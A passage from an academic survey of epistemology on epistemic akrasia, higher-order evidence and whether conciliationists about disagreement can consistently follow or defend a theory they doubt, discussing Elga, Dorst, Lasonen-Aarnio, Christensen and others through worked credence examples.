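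She expects that lowering her credence from .8 to .32 would make her less accurate. If inaccuracy is measured by squared distance from the truth, the expected inaccuracy is .16 for a credence of .8 and about .39 for a credence of .32. Evidence that a credence is irrational is usually also evidence that it is inaccurate. Horowitz points out that the dartboard case is an exception, because high confidence that the dart is on a certain ring is rational only when the dart isn't there.

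Christensen and Elga use a similar example, in which someone looks at an unmarked clock face. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that ideal thinkers make only random errors, never systematic ones, and that both philosophers overlook this. The errors in the dartboard case do follow a pattern, since a thrower who always responds as she should is wrong whenever she is .8 confident that her dart is on a particular ring. If she were certain that she had responded correctly, she could even work out from her credences where the dart was. But as Christensen argues about the clock, someone who has never misread her experience may still have no grounds for being certain that she hasn't misread it this time.

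### New Rational Reflection

Elga shows that the trouble is not peculiar to clocks and dartboards. He states Rational Reflection in terms of credence functions, each of which assigns a credence to every claim. On the supposition that a function f is ideal, meaning perfectly rational for someone in her situation, a person's credence in any claim P should be f(P). Elga then argues as follows:

1. Let f be any function that she thinks might be ideal, and let P be the claim that f is ideal.
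2. On the supposition that f is ideal, her credence in P is 1.
3. So by Rational Reflection, f(P) is 1.
4. So every function that she thinks might be ideal is certain of its own ideality.

She must therefore be certain that a perfectly rational person in her situation would have no doubt about which credences are rational. Elga finds this unacceptable. Suppose ground control warns a perfectly rational pilot that he will almost certainly become hypoxic, but by luck his air stays normal. He should still be unsure whether his credences are rational, and he can recognise that this doubt is reasonable.

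To find the mistake in Rational Reflection, Elga borrows a comparison from Ned Hall. Someone is unsure which of three advisers, Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock, is the true expert. On the supposition that it is Sherlock, she should not simply adopt Sherlock's opinions, because Sherlock may be unsure who the expert is and she is supposing that question settled. She should adopt the opinions that Sherlock has on the supposition that he is the expert. Elga's New Rational Reflection applies this to credence functions:

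cr(P | f is ideal) = f(P | f is ideal)

The thrower satisfies this principle. One function is ideal if and only if the dart is at p. Conditional on that function being ideal, she and the function both assign credence 0 to the dart's being on the ring. Conditional on the ideal function being the one for a point on the ring, both assign credence 1. Her overall credence should therefore be (.2 × 0) + (.8 × 1) = .8, and it is.

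Elga's Pangloss is still irrational under the new principle. He is .99 confident that some peace talks will succeed, although he thinks the rational credence is as likely to be .66 as .99. His credences in success given each of these possibilities must average .99, and neither can exceed 1, so he must be at least .98 confident of success even if he supposes that .66 is rational. He and the thrower both think that their credences are probably too high and certainly not too low. But the thrower would find out where her dart had landed if she learned which credence was rational, whereas Pangloss would learn nothing comparable about the talks.

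### Dorst on rational doubt and akrasia

Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, concludes more generally that if people can rationally be uncertain about what is rational, they can also rationally be akratic. He takes a person to be akratic if her credence differs from her expected rational credence. To support this definition, he imagines a bar marked from 0 to 1, with a weight at each point proportional to how likely the person thinks it is that this is the rational credence. The bar balances only at the weighted average, which is her expected rational credence.

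In Dorst's simplest example, a woman disagrees with Selena, who has the same evidence, about which of the two is rational. Selena is .9 confident that she herself is the rational one. The woman is modest, and has a credence of .5 that Selena is. Her expected rational credence in this claim is

(.5 × .9) + (.5 × .5) = .7

She can't remove the mismatch by moving to .7, because her own credence is one of the two that might be rational, so the average becomes (.7 × .9) + (.3 × .7) = .84. Only two credences match their own averages. One is .9, which would make her agree with Selena and leave no doubt about which credence is rational. The other is 0, which would make her certain that Selena is not the rational one. Dorst uses a theorem that Dov Samet proved in 1997 to show that anyone who knows that rational credences always match the expected rational credence must be certain that rational credences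 leave no room for doubt about which credences are rational.

Someone whose doubts about her own rationality are symmetrical can still violate Rational Reflection. *A modesty proposal* (Carr 2019) gives the example of Jane, who has a credence of .5 in some hypothesis when a reliable friend tells her that someone has almost certainly drugged her tea. The drug makes people's credences too high or too low, and Jane has no more reason to suspect one than the other. She can keep her credence of .5 while doubting that it is rational, and .5 may well be her expected rational credence in the hypothesis. But Rational Reflection also covers claims about which credences are rational. By Elga's proof, Jane can satisfy it for all of these claims only if she is certain that a rational person in her place would not share her doubts.

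Could one deny that it is ever rational to have such doubts? Dorst replies that we would then be unable to explain why disagreement matters. He imagines two judges who have heard the same case:

1. The first judge knows that the same credence in the defendant's liability is rational for both of them.
2. If she knew which credence this was, the second judge's actual opinion would tell her nothing more about whether the defendant was liable.
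3. She should change her credence if she learns that the second judge is less confident than she is.
4. So she should not already be certain which credence is rational.

Defenders of the right-reasons view will reject step 3, but conciliationists cannot. Someone who agrees with Skipper that people should always be certain what to believe might instead reject step 2, and hold that the second judge's opinion matters even to a colleague who already knows what their evidence supports. But that is hard to justify, because the second judge has no way to reach the truth except through that evidence. Conciliationists therefore have their own reason to think Rational Reflection is false, apart from its bad effects on their theory.

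### When evidence misleads about itself

Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on averages. She presents the problem as a conflict between four claims:

1. A belief is rational if and only if it reflects how strongly the person's evidence supports it.
2. Evidence can be radically misleading about what it supports.
3. If claims 1 and 2 are true, akrasia is sometimes rational.
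4. Akrasia is never rational.

Suppose a detective's evidence makes it likely that a suspect is guilty, but also makes it likely that the evidence does not make this likely. According to claim 1, she may believe both that he is guilty and that her evidence does not make this likely.

We might try to avoid the conflict by revising claim 1 to say that the detective may believe he is guilty only if his guilt is likely enough on her evidence and the probability that it is *not* likely enough is at most .5. Lasonen-Aarnio shows that the same problem returns one level up. Suppose his guilt is likely enough, and the probability that it isn't is only .3. The detective may then believe that he is guilty. But her evidence may be misleading about this .3 probability, and make it .95 probable that his guilt is probably not likely enough. She may then also believe that the revised claim forbids her from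 believing that he is guilty. Other theories of rational belief face the same difficulty if they allow people to have false beliefs about when the theories apply.

Lasonen-Aarnio gives up claim 4. She explains what is wrong with most akratic people by distinguishing between believing what one's evidence supports and showing good dispositions in forming beliefs. Akratic people are disposed to mishandle a special class of reasons that are both conclusive and conspicuous, even when their evidence supports their beliefs. Similarly, a driver who ignores her fuel gauge has a bad habit, even if her tank is full.

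Munroe (2023), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence and Rationality*, disagrees and holds that we cannot always rationally believe what we have evidence to believe. The detective's case does not settle which of them is right. But anyone who keeps claim 4 must say which of her two beliefs she should give up, even though her evidence supports both.

### A parallel in arithmetic

In *Logical Akrasia*, Andersen (2024) argues that mathematicians face a related problem. Andersen counts someone as logically akratic if she is committed to a logical principle that her own logical theory does not endorse. For example, an intuitionist doesn't accept that every claim of the form "A or not A" is true, but she may use this law to prove results about her own logic.

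Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, seems to put everyone in a similar position. Anyone who uses it to find out which claims about numbers are true relies on its consistency, because every claim follows from inconsistent axioms. But Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, nobody can prove this from its axioms. Andersen concludes that we must either be agnostic about whether arithmetic is consistent, which would be very odd, or accept a kind of akrasia. Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a new axiom wouldn't avoid the problem, because the same theorem would apply to the enlarged theory.

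Andersen acknowledges that this does not obviously break the ban on epistemic akrasia. The axioms contain no rule against believing that they are consistent. To turn the example into epistemic akrasia, he has to suppose that the mathematician thinks she may believe a logical principle only if Peano arithmetic proves it. He suggests that she could reject this restriction.

She should, because she can have other grounds for thinking the axioms consistent. They seem true of the natural numbers, and Gerhard Gentzen proved them consistent in 1936 by a method that goes beyond them. Her situation is more like that of Plantinga's classical foundationalist, whose standard does not support itself, than that of Anya, who has evidence that she has made a mistake.

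### What the inconsistency argument needs

Critics of conciliationism cannot use Rational Reflection as premise 3. Premise 2 says that evidence can make it rational to doubt a true theory of rational belief, and people who doubt such a theory will usually also be unsure which credences are rational. If they can recognise that these doubts are reasonable, Elga's proof shows that Rational Reflection is false. Littlejohn's complaint that premises 2 and 3 could not both be true is therefore right on this reading of premise 3.

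New Rational Reflection is compatible with premise 2 and strong enough for the argument. Suppose Apollo thinks that either the equal weight view or the right-reasons view describes the ideal credences. Which view is correct has no bearing on a baseball player's injury, so supposing that either is right does not change the credences the two views recommend, .5 and .7. Apollo is therefore in the same position as Pangloss, not the dart thrower, and New Rational Reflection requires the same average as before, .6, whereas the equal weight view requires .5.

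New Rational Reflection removes one of the conciliationist's difficulties. Under the mixing rule, Connie had to move from a credence of .5 in her own theory to 2/3. Under the new principle, she averages 1 and 0 instead, which leaves any credence unchanged. So she can stay at .5, and she no longer has to reason that she should doubt conciliationism because it is probably true.

In more extreme cases, the critic could use the simple ban on akrasia. If enough determined opponents bring Apollo's credence in the equal weight view close to 0, he will believe that a credence of .5 about the player is irrational, although the equal weight view still requires it. But the critic then has to explain why the ban holds for Apollo when it fails in the dartboard case. Elga's constraint doesn't help her, because it applies only to people who are certain what is rational, and averaging never brings Apollo's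 credence in his theory all the way to 0.

New Rational Reflection also makes the argument much narrower than it first appeared. A theory of disagreement could satisfy the principle by recommending .6 to people who are as unsure of the theory as Apollo is. Minimal Humility can also satisfy it if it requires only some loss of confidence, because someone who doubts Minimal Humility should not regain all her confidence while she still gives that theory any credence. The argument therefore works against theories that require a fixed response however much people doubt them, such as the simple equal weight view, but not against every modest theory.

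Even this depends on whether New Rational Reflection is true, and its defenders cannot support it just by pointing out how absurd akrasia seems, because it permits some very odd akratic states. In one of Dorst's examples, Sybil and Phan are each .9 confident that the other is the rational one. If Sybil is in fact rational, she is .9 confident that Phan is, and also .9 confident that the rational credence that Phan is rational is only .1. Yet she does not violate the principle, because she and Phan agree about who is rational once they both suppose that a particular one of them is.

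Elga's comparison with a panel of experts is the better argument for New Rational Reflection. It assumes that we should treat rational credences as a guide to the truth. Christensen accepts that conciliationists who doubt their theory can violate the principle, but he denies that people must always treat rational credences as a guide to the truth.

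## Whether it can be rational to follow a theory one doubts

Suppose a philosopher has lowered her credence in internalism to .52, as conciliationism required, and critics have since made her doubt conciliationism. If she stays at .52, she has an opinion that she thinks may be irrational. The inconsistency argument assumes that she cannot rationally do this. Christensen has defended her in three papers. In 2013 he thought she would fall short of some ideal whatever she did. In 2021 he argued that she need not fall short at all, and in 2026 he rejected his 2021 explanation of why she need not.

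### Ideals that conflict

In 2013 Christensen denied premise 4, that a correct theory never makes incompatible demands. He thinks that rational people respect evidence of their own mistakes and keep their beliefs in line with their opinions about what is rational. Together these ideals explain why the exhausted doctor should recheck her diagnosis. The first requires her to suspect that she is more confident than the test results warrant. The second then requires her to become less confident.

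The same ideals led the philosopher to a credence of .52 in internalism. But now that able colleagues reject conciliationism, respect for evidence of error requires her to doubt it too, and she begins to suspect that .52 is too low. If she raises her credence, she gives too little weight to the colleagues who reject internalism, but if she keeps it at .52, it no longer fits her opinion about which credence is rational.

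Christensen concludes that both ideals are correct and that the believer cannot fully satisfy both. Similarly, someone who has promised to be in two places at noon will break one of the promises, but this does not show that promises never bind.

He also argues that such conflicts arise even when nobody doubts a theory of rational belief. Suppose a student sees that some premises entail a conclusion and then learns that she has taken a drug that ruins people's logical reasoning. If she loses confidence in the conclusion but not in the premises, her beliefs are no longer logically coherent. If she stays confident in the conclusion, she ignores good evidence that her reasoning is unreliable. Anyone who thinks that learning about the drug should affect her confidence already has to accept a conflict of this sort.

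### A rule that its discoverer should doubt

Elga argued that a fundamental rule must require certainty in its own correctness. Christensen replies by imagining a single "Über-rule" that specifies the best response to every possible body of evidence, though he doesn't claim that there is one. Nobody could do better by departing from it, so no other rule governs its use. It would presumably be enormously complicated, and if an epistemologist managed to write it down, other able epistemologists would dispute it. Given the complexity and the disagreement, she should not be certain that she had got it exactly right. Since the Über-rule specifies the best response to that evidence too, it requires her to doubt that it is correct.

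If she keeps following the rule, some of her beliefs will conflict with her opinions about rationality. Christensen finds this regrettable but thinks she has no better option, because to be certain she would have to dismiss strong evidence that she is fallible.

He does not think people should always sacrifice the fit between their beliefs and their opinions about rationality, and this complicates his defence of conciliationism. If the best response for the philosopher is to move above .52, conciliationism is wrong about what she should believe, all things considered. If the best response is to stay at .52, conciliationism is right, but premise 3 is false, since she rationally doubts the theory and need not change the beliefs it governs. The appeal to conflicting ideals explains why staying at .52 might feel wrong even if it is best, but does not show that staying is best.

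### The price of conflicting ideals

Many epistemologists think that rational credences obey the laws of probability, which require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. But if an expert logician mistakenly tells someone that a theorem is not a logical truth, her best credence in it may be well below 1. So on Christensen's view, the best credences sometimes break the laws of probability. He doubts that any simple formula could replace these laws, or that there is a simple rule for weighing one ideal against another.

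He thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback. Epistemologists can still study what logic requires by setting self-doubt aside. People who rationally violate the laws of probability also no longer count as counterexamples, because an ideal can still apply to someone who has good reason to fall short of it.

Christensen also considers the worry that his view is a "get out of jail free" card, since the defender of any incoherent theory could claim that her ideals conflict. He answers that the conflicts he accepts all arise when people reflect critically on their own thinking, where some incoherence is unsurprising. This limits the excuse, but conciliationists are not the only ones who can still use it. Weintraub reports Jason Decker's point that a defender of the right-reasons view could also accept two ideals, respecting the evidence and respecting evidence of one's errors, and always favour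 the first. To answer Decker, Christensen has to rely on cases like that of the exhausted doctor, in which favouring the original evidence seems plainly wrong.

Weintraub's own proposal is that the conciliationist decide how far to trust her theory before she applies it. This would spare her the uncomfortable choice, unless her theory is the simple equal weight view, which still applies to people who doubt it.

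### Chen and the logic problem

By 2021 Christensen no longer thought that someone who follows a theory she doubts must be violating an ideal. He denied premise 3, and with it the view that akrasia is irrational in itself. One of his main examples comes from *Disagreement, Drugs, Etc* (2016), where he had found that the most promising account of higher-order evidence leads to akrasia.

Chen has strong evidence that she has taken a drug that makes people get logic problems wrong 90 per cent of the time while feeling perfectly clear-headed. She is then given an argument and asked whether it is valid. It is in fact invalid. Suppose she responds as rationally as anyone could:

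1. Chen works through the argument and correctly judges it invalid.
2. Because of what she knows about the drug, she reverses this verdict and becomes about .9 confident that the argument is valid.
3. By the same theory of rationality, someone with her evidence about the drug who was looking at a valid argument would judge it valid, reverse that verdict, and end up only about .1 confident that it was valid.
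4. Chen believes that she is looking at a valid argument.
5. So she should believe that the rational credence for her is about .1, not .9.

Her expected rational credence is (.9 × .1) + (.1 × .9) = .18, but she has no reason to adopt it. If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, she expects an inaccuracy of .09 from her present credence and about .61 from a credence of .18. According to her theory, perfectly rational people in her position reach the wrong answer, so learning that her credence is irrational would give her some evidence that it is accurate.

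Anya, the tired medical resident, differs because her evidence that she has calculated a dose irrationally is also evidence that the dose is wrong. Most akratic people are like Anya, and Christensen infers that akrasia is usually irrational only because irrational beliefs are usually inaccurate. Sophie Horowitz had explained the dartboard case in much the same way.

Someone might reject step 3 and hold that Chen should be .9 confident that the argument is valid simply because it looks invalid to her, whatever its actual form. Then she would have no reason to think her credence irrational. Christensen objects that this makes the argument itself irrelevant. A student who carelessly misread a valid argument as invalid and then reversed her verdict would be exactly as rational as Chen. This result is odd, but some people may still prefer it to akrasia.

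Chen can correct for the drug because it affects only her logic. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen described a worse drug, which gives people wildly inaccurate beliefs about everything, including how to avoid the errors it causes. He said he didn't know the rational reaction to learning that one has taken it ("It beats me").

### Misled about what rationality is

Chen's example does not yet help the philosopher who doubts conciliationism, because Chen never doubts her theory of rationality. Christensen adapts a more relevant example from Zach Barnett. Chitra is a student whose professors all accept Deductive Purism, the theory that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They grant that beliefs based on past experience are generally accurate, but think such beliefs lack the right kind of support. Chitra has excellent reason to trust these experts about rationality, so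 she becomes confident of their theory, which is false. At lunch she wonders whether her sandwich will nourish or poison her. She should surely stay confident that it will nourish her, although she now thinks this confidence is irrational.

Chitra violates even New Rational Reflection, which Chen and the dart thrower satisfy. Suppose she is .8 confident of Deductive Purism, which recommends a credence of .5 that her sandwich will nourish her. Under New Rational Reflection, her credence can then be at most (.8 × .5) + (.2 × 1) = .6. But if .95 was reasonable before she took the course, it is hard to believe that the course should have lowered her credence that far.

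Nobody defends Deductive Purism, but Christensen points out that serious philosophers defend theories on which rationality depends partly on something other than accuracy. Robert Nozick counted the practical consequences of holding a belief, and others think its moral implications matter. A defender of New Rational Reflection can reject all these theories, but the principle is supposed to allow for rational uncertainty about what is rational, and it fails when someone gives one of the theories substantial credence because experts endorse it.

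Christensen applies the lesson to Alma, a conciliationist who is .9 confident of physicalism, the view that everything is physical. She meets Bento, a better philosopher, who rejects both physicalism and conciliationism. Bento thinks rational people form their own opinions of the evidence, and that deferring to others gives up intellectual autonomy. Alma lowers her credence in both physicalism and conciliationism to .3. She now thinks her original .9 was probably the rational credence in physicalism. But it would be rational because she formed it autonomously, and an autonomous opinion need not be accurate. Since she considers Bento the more reliable philosopher, she can reasonably expect to be closer to the truth at .3.

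### An objection built on accuracy

A critic might drop the link between beliefs and opinions about rationality, and argue instead from opinions about accuracy. Christensen tests this argument with the example of Eva, a conciliationist who is .9 confident of physicalism. Her peer Felix is .1 confident of it, so she moves to .5. Felix then tells her that the most accurate credences in philosophy are those in a monthly guide, *Philosophically Appropriate Credences*, rather than those conciliationism recommends. Eva conciliates about this too, and comes to expect her theory and the guide to be equally accurate. The guide recommends a credence of .1 in physicalism, so it seems that she should average .5 and .1 and move to .3, although conciliationism has already required .5.

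Christensen replies that this counts Felix's opinion twice. If a friend recommends a weather service that predicts rain, Eva should become more confident of rain. She should not become more confident again on learning that her friend expects rain because of that forecast. Similarly, if Felix takes his opinions from the guide, his credence and the guide's are a single piece of evidence. If he reached his opinion independently, Eva has two pieces of evidence against physicalism and should lower her credence below .5. But conciliationism itself requires this, as it would if she had met two dissenting peers.

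Here, unlike in the original objection, evidence about the accuracy of a credence in physicalism is also evidence about physicalism. A conciliatory theory can therefore take it into account from the start and recommend a single credence for Eva's whole situation. The reply works only for a theory flexible enough to do this. A rule that required peers to average their initial credences, whatever else they learned, would give Eva the wrong answer.

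### How it looks to the believer

Many philosophers deny that akrasia can be rational because they cannot see how akratic beliefs could make sense to the person who has them. Titelbaum thinks such beliefs are in tension with one another. Littlejohn finds the akratic person's state of mind opaque, and Declan Smithies argues that her beliefs could not survive her own justified reflection.

Christensen agrees about Anya. She would have no good answer if someone asked how she could be so sure of the dose while admitting that her confidence is probably irrational. But Chen can answer that rational people who take this drug get the wrong result, and Chitra can answer that her professors think beliefs like hers are nearly always true. Chen and Chitra have each reflected on their beliefs and found no reason to think them false.

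The critics might insist that anyone with a false theory of rationality has a rational flaw. Christensen argues that even then, the flaw would lie in the theory, and Chitra would not remove it by giving up her belief about the sandwich. Similarly, an apology is fitting only when the person apologising has done something wrong, but that doesn't make apologising wrong.

He has similar replies to two other worries. Dorst objects that people like Chen will expect to lose money if they bet rationally. But Chen expects to lose only if she bets on the answer she mistakenly thinks it would be rational to believe. It is actually rational for her to bet on "valid", and she expects to win that bet. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that akratic people, even when their beliefs fit their evidence, show a bad disposition to ignore evidence of irrationality. But nothing suggests that Chitra would ignore evidence that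 she had miscalculated a dose while exhausted. She disregards a belief's irrationality only when her theory implies that it is no sign of error.

Luzon, in *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions*, offers an argument that does not depend on how akrasia looks from the inside:

1. Suppose someone believes "p, but my evidence does not support p."
2. If her evidence supports this whole claim, it supports p.
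3. In that case the second half of the claim is false, and so is the whole.
4. So the claim cannot be both true and supported by her evidence, as she can easily work out.
5. Nobody should believe a claim that she can easily know is not both true and supported by her evidence.
6. So she should not believe it.

Luzon adds that if people should not believe the whole claim, they should not believe both halves separately either. The argument is meant to apply to rationality and justification as well as evidential support.

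Defenders of akrasia will reject premise 5, as Luzon expects. Luzon argues for it by starting from the principle that evidence never supports what a person knows to be false, and extending it to claims she knows to be false if her evidence supports them. The argument is that a status that recommended such claims would be like a witness who talks to a detective despite knowing that whatever he says will be false. But the extension is doubtful, because a person who knows only that a claim is false *if* her evidence supports it lacks the decisive reason to reject it that she would have if she knew it was false. She has a reason to reject it only to the extent that she thinks her evidence does support it, and the akratic person thinks it doesn't.

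If Chitra is rational, she falsely believes that her confidence about the sandwich is irrational. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio point out in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* that rational akrasia always involves a false belief. But they add that holding that every rational belief is true would not fit with the case against akrasia.

### Right rather than rational

Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, returns to the self-undermining problem with a broader principle, Modest Believing, which requires that people's confidence appropriately reflect evidence of their own fallibility. Philosophers have plenty of such evidence. David Bourget, analysing a 2020 survey of the profession, found that a philosopher picked at random will probably disagree with you on about half of its 100 questions.

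Modini is a beginner whose way of forming beliefs satisfies this principle. She thinks about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in two boxes based on whether it expects the chooser to take both or only one. She is .95 confident that the chooser should take both. Then she learns that a bit over 70 per cent of decision theorists agree and more than 20 per cent don't, and her confidence drops to .75. Later she meets some senior students who have been reading Ayn Rand. They accept Authentic Believing, on which rational people rely on the judgment of their own minds and never lower their confidence just because they might be fallible. Modini has good reason to think that these students know more about rationality than she does, so she comes to favour their false theory, but her confidence that the chooser should take both boxes stays at .75.

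One of the students asks how she could rationally have come to accept Authentic Believing by deferring to other people. She concedes the point, but says that if she ignored her own fallibility she would end up with inaccurate beliefs, and that she would rather be right than rational.

Lewis's requirement of immodesty concerns only a method's estimate of its own accuracy, not whether the method is rational. So Modini's method can be immodest in Lewis's sense even though she thinks its results are probably irrational, and Lewis's argument gives her no reason to be dogmatic about Modest Believing. Her expectation that the method is accurate also seems to explain why her akrasia is reasonable, much as Christensen explained Chen's and Chitra's akrasia.

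### Why the appeal to accuracy fails

Christensen then argues that this explanation cannot work in general. Armod is in Modini's position, but he has never heard of measuring the accuracy of a credence, and may not know what the square of a number is. He could hardly make sense of his credence of .75 by calculating that it has the lowest expected squared distance from the truth. Yet that credence seems just as reasonable for him as for her.

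A defender of the explanation might blame Armod's lack of mathematics. But he could be an excellent mathematician and still be modest about philosophy, and the right way to measure accuracy is a philosophical question. Suppose the senior students persuade him to measure inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth instead of squared distance. Given his credence of .75 that the chooser should take both boxes, he expects these inaccuracies:

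| Measure | His credence of .75 | An "authentic" credence of .95 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | .19 | .23 |
| Plain distance | .375 | .275 |

So he now expects the authentic credence to be more accurate as well as more rational. Modini's answer is no longer available to him.

That does not make his credence of .75 irrational. Suppose a coin is biased to land heads 60 per cent of the time. The sensible credence in heads is .6, which has an expected plain distance from the truth of (.6 × .4) + (.4 × .6) = .48. A credence of 1 has an expected distance of only .4, but nobody should become certain of heads just because she has accepted this measure. If people had to minimise expected plain distance, the only rational credences would be 0, .5 and 1.

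Armod might even meet philosophers who deny that credences can be accurate. Scott Sturgeon, for example, denies this of all credences except very high and very low ones. People who apply Modest Believing to all their philosophical opinions may therefore have to doubt the views about accuracy that were supposed to make their akrasia reasonable.

### Why no such appeal is needed

Christensen thinks the mistake was to suppose that rational people need views about the accuracy of their credences. If someone has watched many throws of a die and a sixth of them landed on two, she should be 1/6 confident that the next one will too. She need not have thought about accuracy, and if she does expect 1/6 to be the most accurate credence, she expects this because 1/6 is already her credence.

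He makes the same point about evidence of error. Stu does a calculation, becomes confident of the answer, and then learns that he is hypoxic. He would be irrational to stay confident while admitting that his confidence is probably irrational, but Stu's opinion about rationality does not explain why. He should still lose confidence even if he has no concept of rational belief and knows only that hypoxic people often become sure of wrong answers. The same is true if he accepts an extreme version of Authentic Believing, on which any authentic belief is rational and hypoxia therefore does not threaten the rationality of his answer.

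This answers Weatherson's argument, which Christensen had accepted in 2013, that a conciliationist who denies premise 3 loses the motivation for her theory. Stu's case suggests a simpler motivation. The diner should lose confidence in $43 because people who calculate as well as she does have disagreed with her and she may well have added wrongly. She can see this without any view about rationality. This reply does not address Weatherson's separate objection that the bill, which she still has in front of her, supports $43.

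It also gives a better verdict than Matheson's priority rule when distinguished philosophers persuade Aisha, the pilot, that hypoxia never makes it rational to lose confidence. According to Christensen, she should still doubt her fuel calculation, regardless of what they have taught her about the word "rational".

For Christensen, whether someone should revise a belief when she gets evidence that it is irrational depends on what she takes rationality to be. If she thinks that rational beliefs respect logic and the best explanation of the evidence, evidence that her belief is irrational will usually be evidence that it fails in one of these ways, which is a reason to revise it. Armod has learned only that his credence is not authentic, which has no bearing on Newcomb's problem, just as the colour of a die has no bearing on whether it will land on two.

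### Critics who care about the evidence

Modini and Alma have convenient opponents, whose theories put authenticity or autonomy ahead of accuracy. Weintraub's objection to the 2021 paper is that conciliationists also disagree about how far to conciliate, even though they all aim at accuracy. Suppose a defender of the equal weight view is .9 confident of physicalism and her peer is .1 confident. Her theory requires her to move to .5. Her peer is also a conciliationist, but he thinks people should move only a fifth of the way toward a peer's view, which would take her to .74. If she also splits the difference with him about their theories, she will think .5 and .74 equally likely to be rational.

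She cannot use Modini's excuse. Neither theory allows rational credences to be systematically less accurate than irrational ones, so any reason to think a credence of .5 is irrationally low is also a reason to think it is inaccurate. Weintraub notes that the right-reasons view is also about evidence, but she prefers the milder example because it is unclear what that view requires of people who have misjudged their evidence.

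Christensen's latest account does not remove the difficulty, because on that account she seems to be right. Both theories are about how well beliefs fit the evidence. If the peer's theory may well be right, the defender of the equal weight view has reason to suspect that .5 does not fit her evidence. Christensen thinks this sort of reason usually calls for revision, and it is much less like learning that a die is red.

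But a conciliationist can reply to Weintraub as Christensen replied to the objection about Eva and the guide. If the peer's opinion about how far to move is relevant to physicalism, a good conciliatory theory will take it into account with everything else and require a single credence, perhaps about .6. The theory itself then requires the revision, and does not also require .5. If his opinion is not relevant to physicalism, it gives her no reason to move from .5.

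A defender of Modest Believing can give this reply, because the principle requires only that confidence "appropriately" reflect evidence of fallibility. Christensen admits that the principle is vague, but its vagueness helps him here. The simple equal weight view requires a confidence of .5 no matter how much its defender comes to doubt the view, so she can stay at .5 only by ignoring what may be good evidence against doing so.

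## Using and defending a theory without believing it

Modini, the beginner in Christensen's latest paper, keeps allowing for her own fallibility even after she comes to think that doing so is irrational. She has no theory to defend, but a philosopher who argues for conciliationism in print also has to explain how she can argue for it when, by her own standard, she should not be confident that it is true. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that disagreement from excellent epistemologists had made him significantly less confident in the theory, but that he was probably still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be."

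Conciliationists have suggested several attitudes that such a philosopher could take to her theory instead of believing it.

### Waiting for agreement

In 2009 Christensen suggested that conciliationists could keep producing arguments in the hope that "consensus will blossom" and everyone will one day be able to believe the theory rationally. Researchers do best when they pursue different lines of research, so someone might as well pursue this one. By 2013 Christensen thought he had been too optimistic, because future agreement would not answer the charge of inconsistency. If that charge is sound, a consensus in favour of conciliationism would be misleading evidence. But the charge relies on premise 3, which Christensen has since rejected.

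Dixon thinks that agreement will almost certainly never come, and adds that defenders of steadfast views do not believe philosophers will ever agree on conciliationism, because they think it is false. Dixon concludes that peers dispute even the claim that the problem is temporary. This does not follow, because people can expect a consensus they would regard as a mistake. An atheist, for example, might predict that everyone will be religious in a thousand years. Dixon's general pessimism about philosophy is much harder to answer.

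A conciliationist who gives her theory a credence of .4 can still hope that it will win agreement, but that hope does not settle what she may do in the meantime. In particular, it does not entitle her to assert the theory.

### A rule of thumb near the truth

Frances suspends judgment about a conciliatory principle of his own but still follows it in his intellectual life. He allows that the principle may be completely false, but he believes it is close to an important truth, and closer than its steadfast rivals, which makes it a good rule of thumb. His conduct therefore fits his opinions, and he does not have to defend akrasia.

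People often use theories without believing them, as when an engineer designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics while knowing that it is not exactly true. But physicists agree that Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for bridges, while able epistemologists dispute the claim that conciliationism is closer to the truth than steadfast views. Christensen points out that Frances therefore violates his own principle if he stays confident in that claim. Even if no actual philosopher disputed it, some possible ones would, and that is enough to raise the inconsistency argument again.

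Frances could retreat to a less disputed claim. As Dixon notes, even some opponents of conciliationism, such as Thomas Kelly, find the restaurant bill case compelling. A conciliationist could probably still believe that a peer's dissent often calls for some loss of confidence. But she cannot determine from this belief whether to lower her credence in internalism from .9 to .85 or to .52, and conciliationists disagree with moderate defenders of steadfast views mainly about how much to change one's credence.

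### Conciliating without an opinion about it

Littlejohn proposes that people can conciliate without confidence even in a weaker claim. They need no opinion about conciliationism, just as a utilitarian can kiss his mistress without thinking about the common good. Littlejohn distinguishes conforming to a norm, which requires only not violating it, from complying with it, which also requires believing that it applies to you and acting out of respect for it. For example, nearly everyone conforms to the norm against eating the neighbours' pets, though few people have ever thought about it.

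He concludes that if conciliationism is correct, it may be right to be dogmatically conciliatory, which means continuing to conciliate however objectionable doing so seems to oneself and to others. Unlike Elga's exemption, which requires certainty about the theory, this is compatible with suspending judgment about conciliationism.

Littlejohn does not count this as akrasia, since suspending judgment about whether one ought to conciliate differs from believing that one ought not to. He admits that his conclusion "doesn't sound all that plausible" when stated baldly. Dixon suggests that if people's policies should rest on rational beliefs, a policy of conciliating will be irrational too. But the lover has a good reason for the kiss that has nothing to do with utilitarianism, and the diner's reason to doubt her sum likewise does not depend on conciliationism.

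A more serious difficulty is that a philosopher could be dogmatically steadfast in the same way, keeping her original credences while suspending judgment about whether she is permitted to. Littlejohn's distinction explains how people can follow a norm they doubt, but it gives them no reason to follow one norm rather than another.

It also does little to help someone who wants to argue for conciliationism. The lover needs no opinion about utilitarianism, but a philosopher who argues in print that people should kiss for the sake of the common good can hardly claim to have none.

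### Endorsement

Fleisher thinks that researchers in every field have this problem. Most new theories turn out to be false, the evidence seldom settles which is best, and able colleagues disagree. Researchers would usually be irrational to believe their own theories, yet inquiry goes better when they defend them stubbornly. Fleisher calls the attitude they should take "endorsement". Someone who endorses a claim within a field of research typically

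- is ready to assert it there;
- takes herself to be obliged to defend it;
- uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
- plans her research partly around it;
- stays committed to it when contrary evidence turns up;
- does not know that it is false; and
- aims, by endorsing it, to help inquiry succeed.

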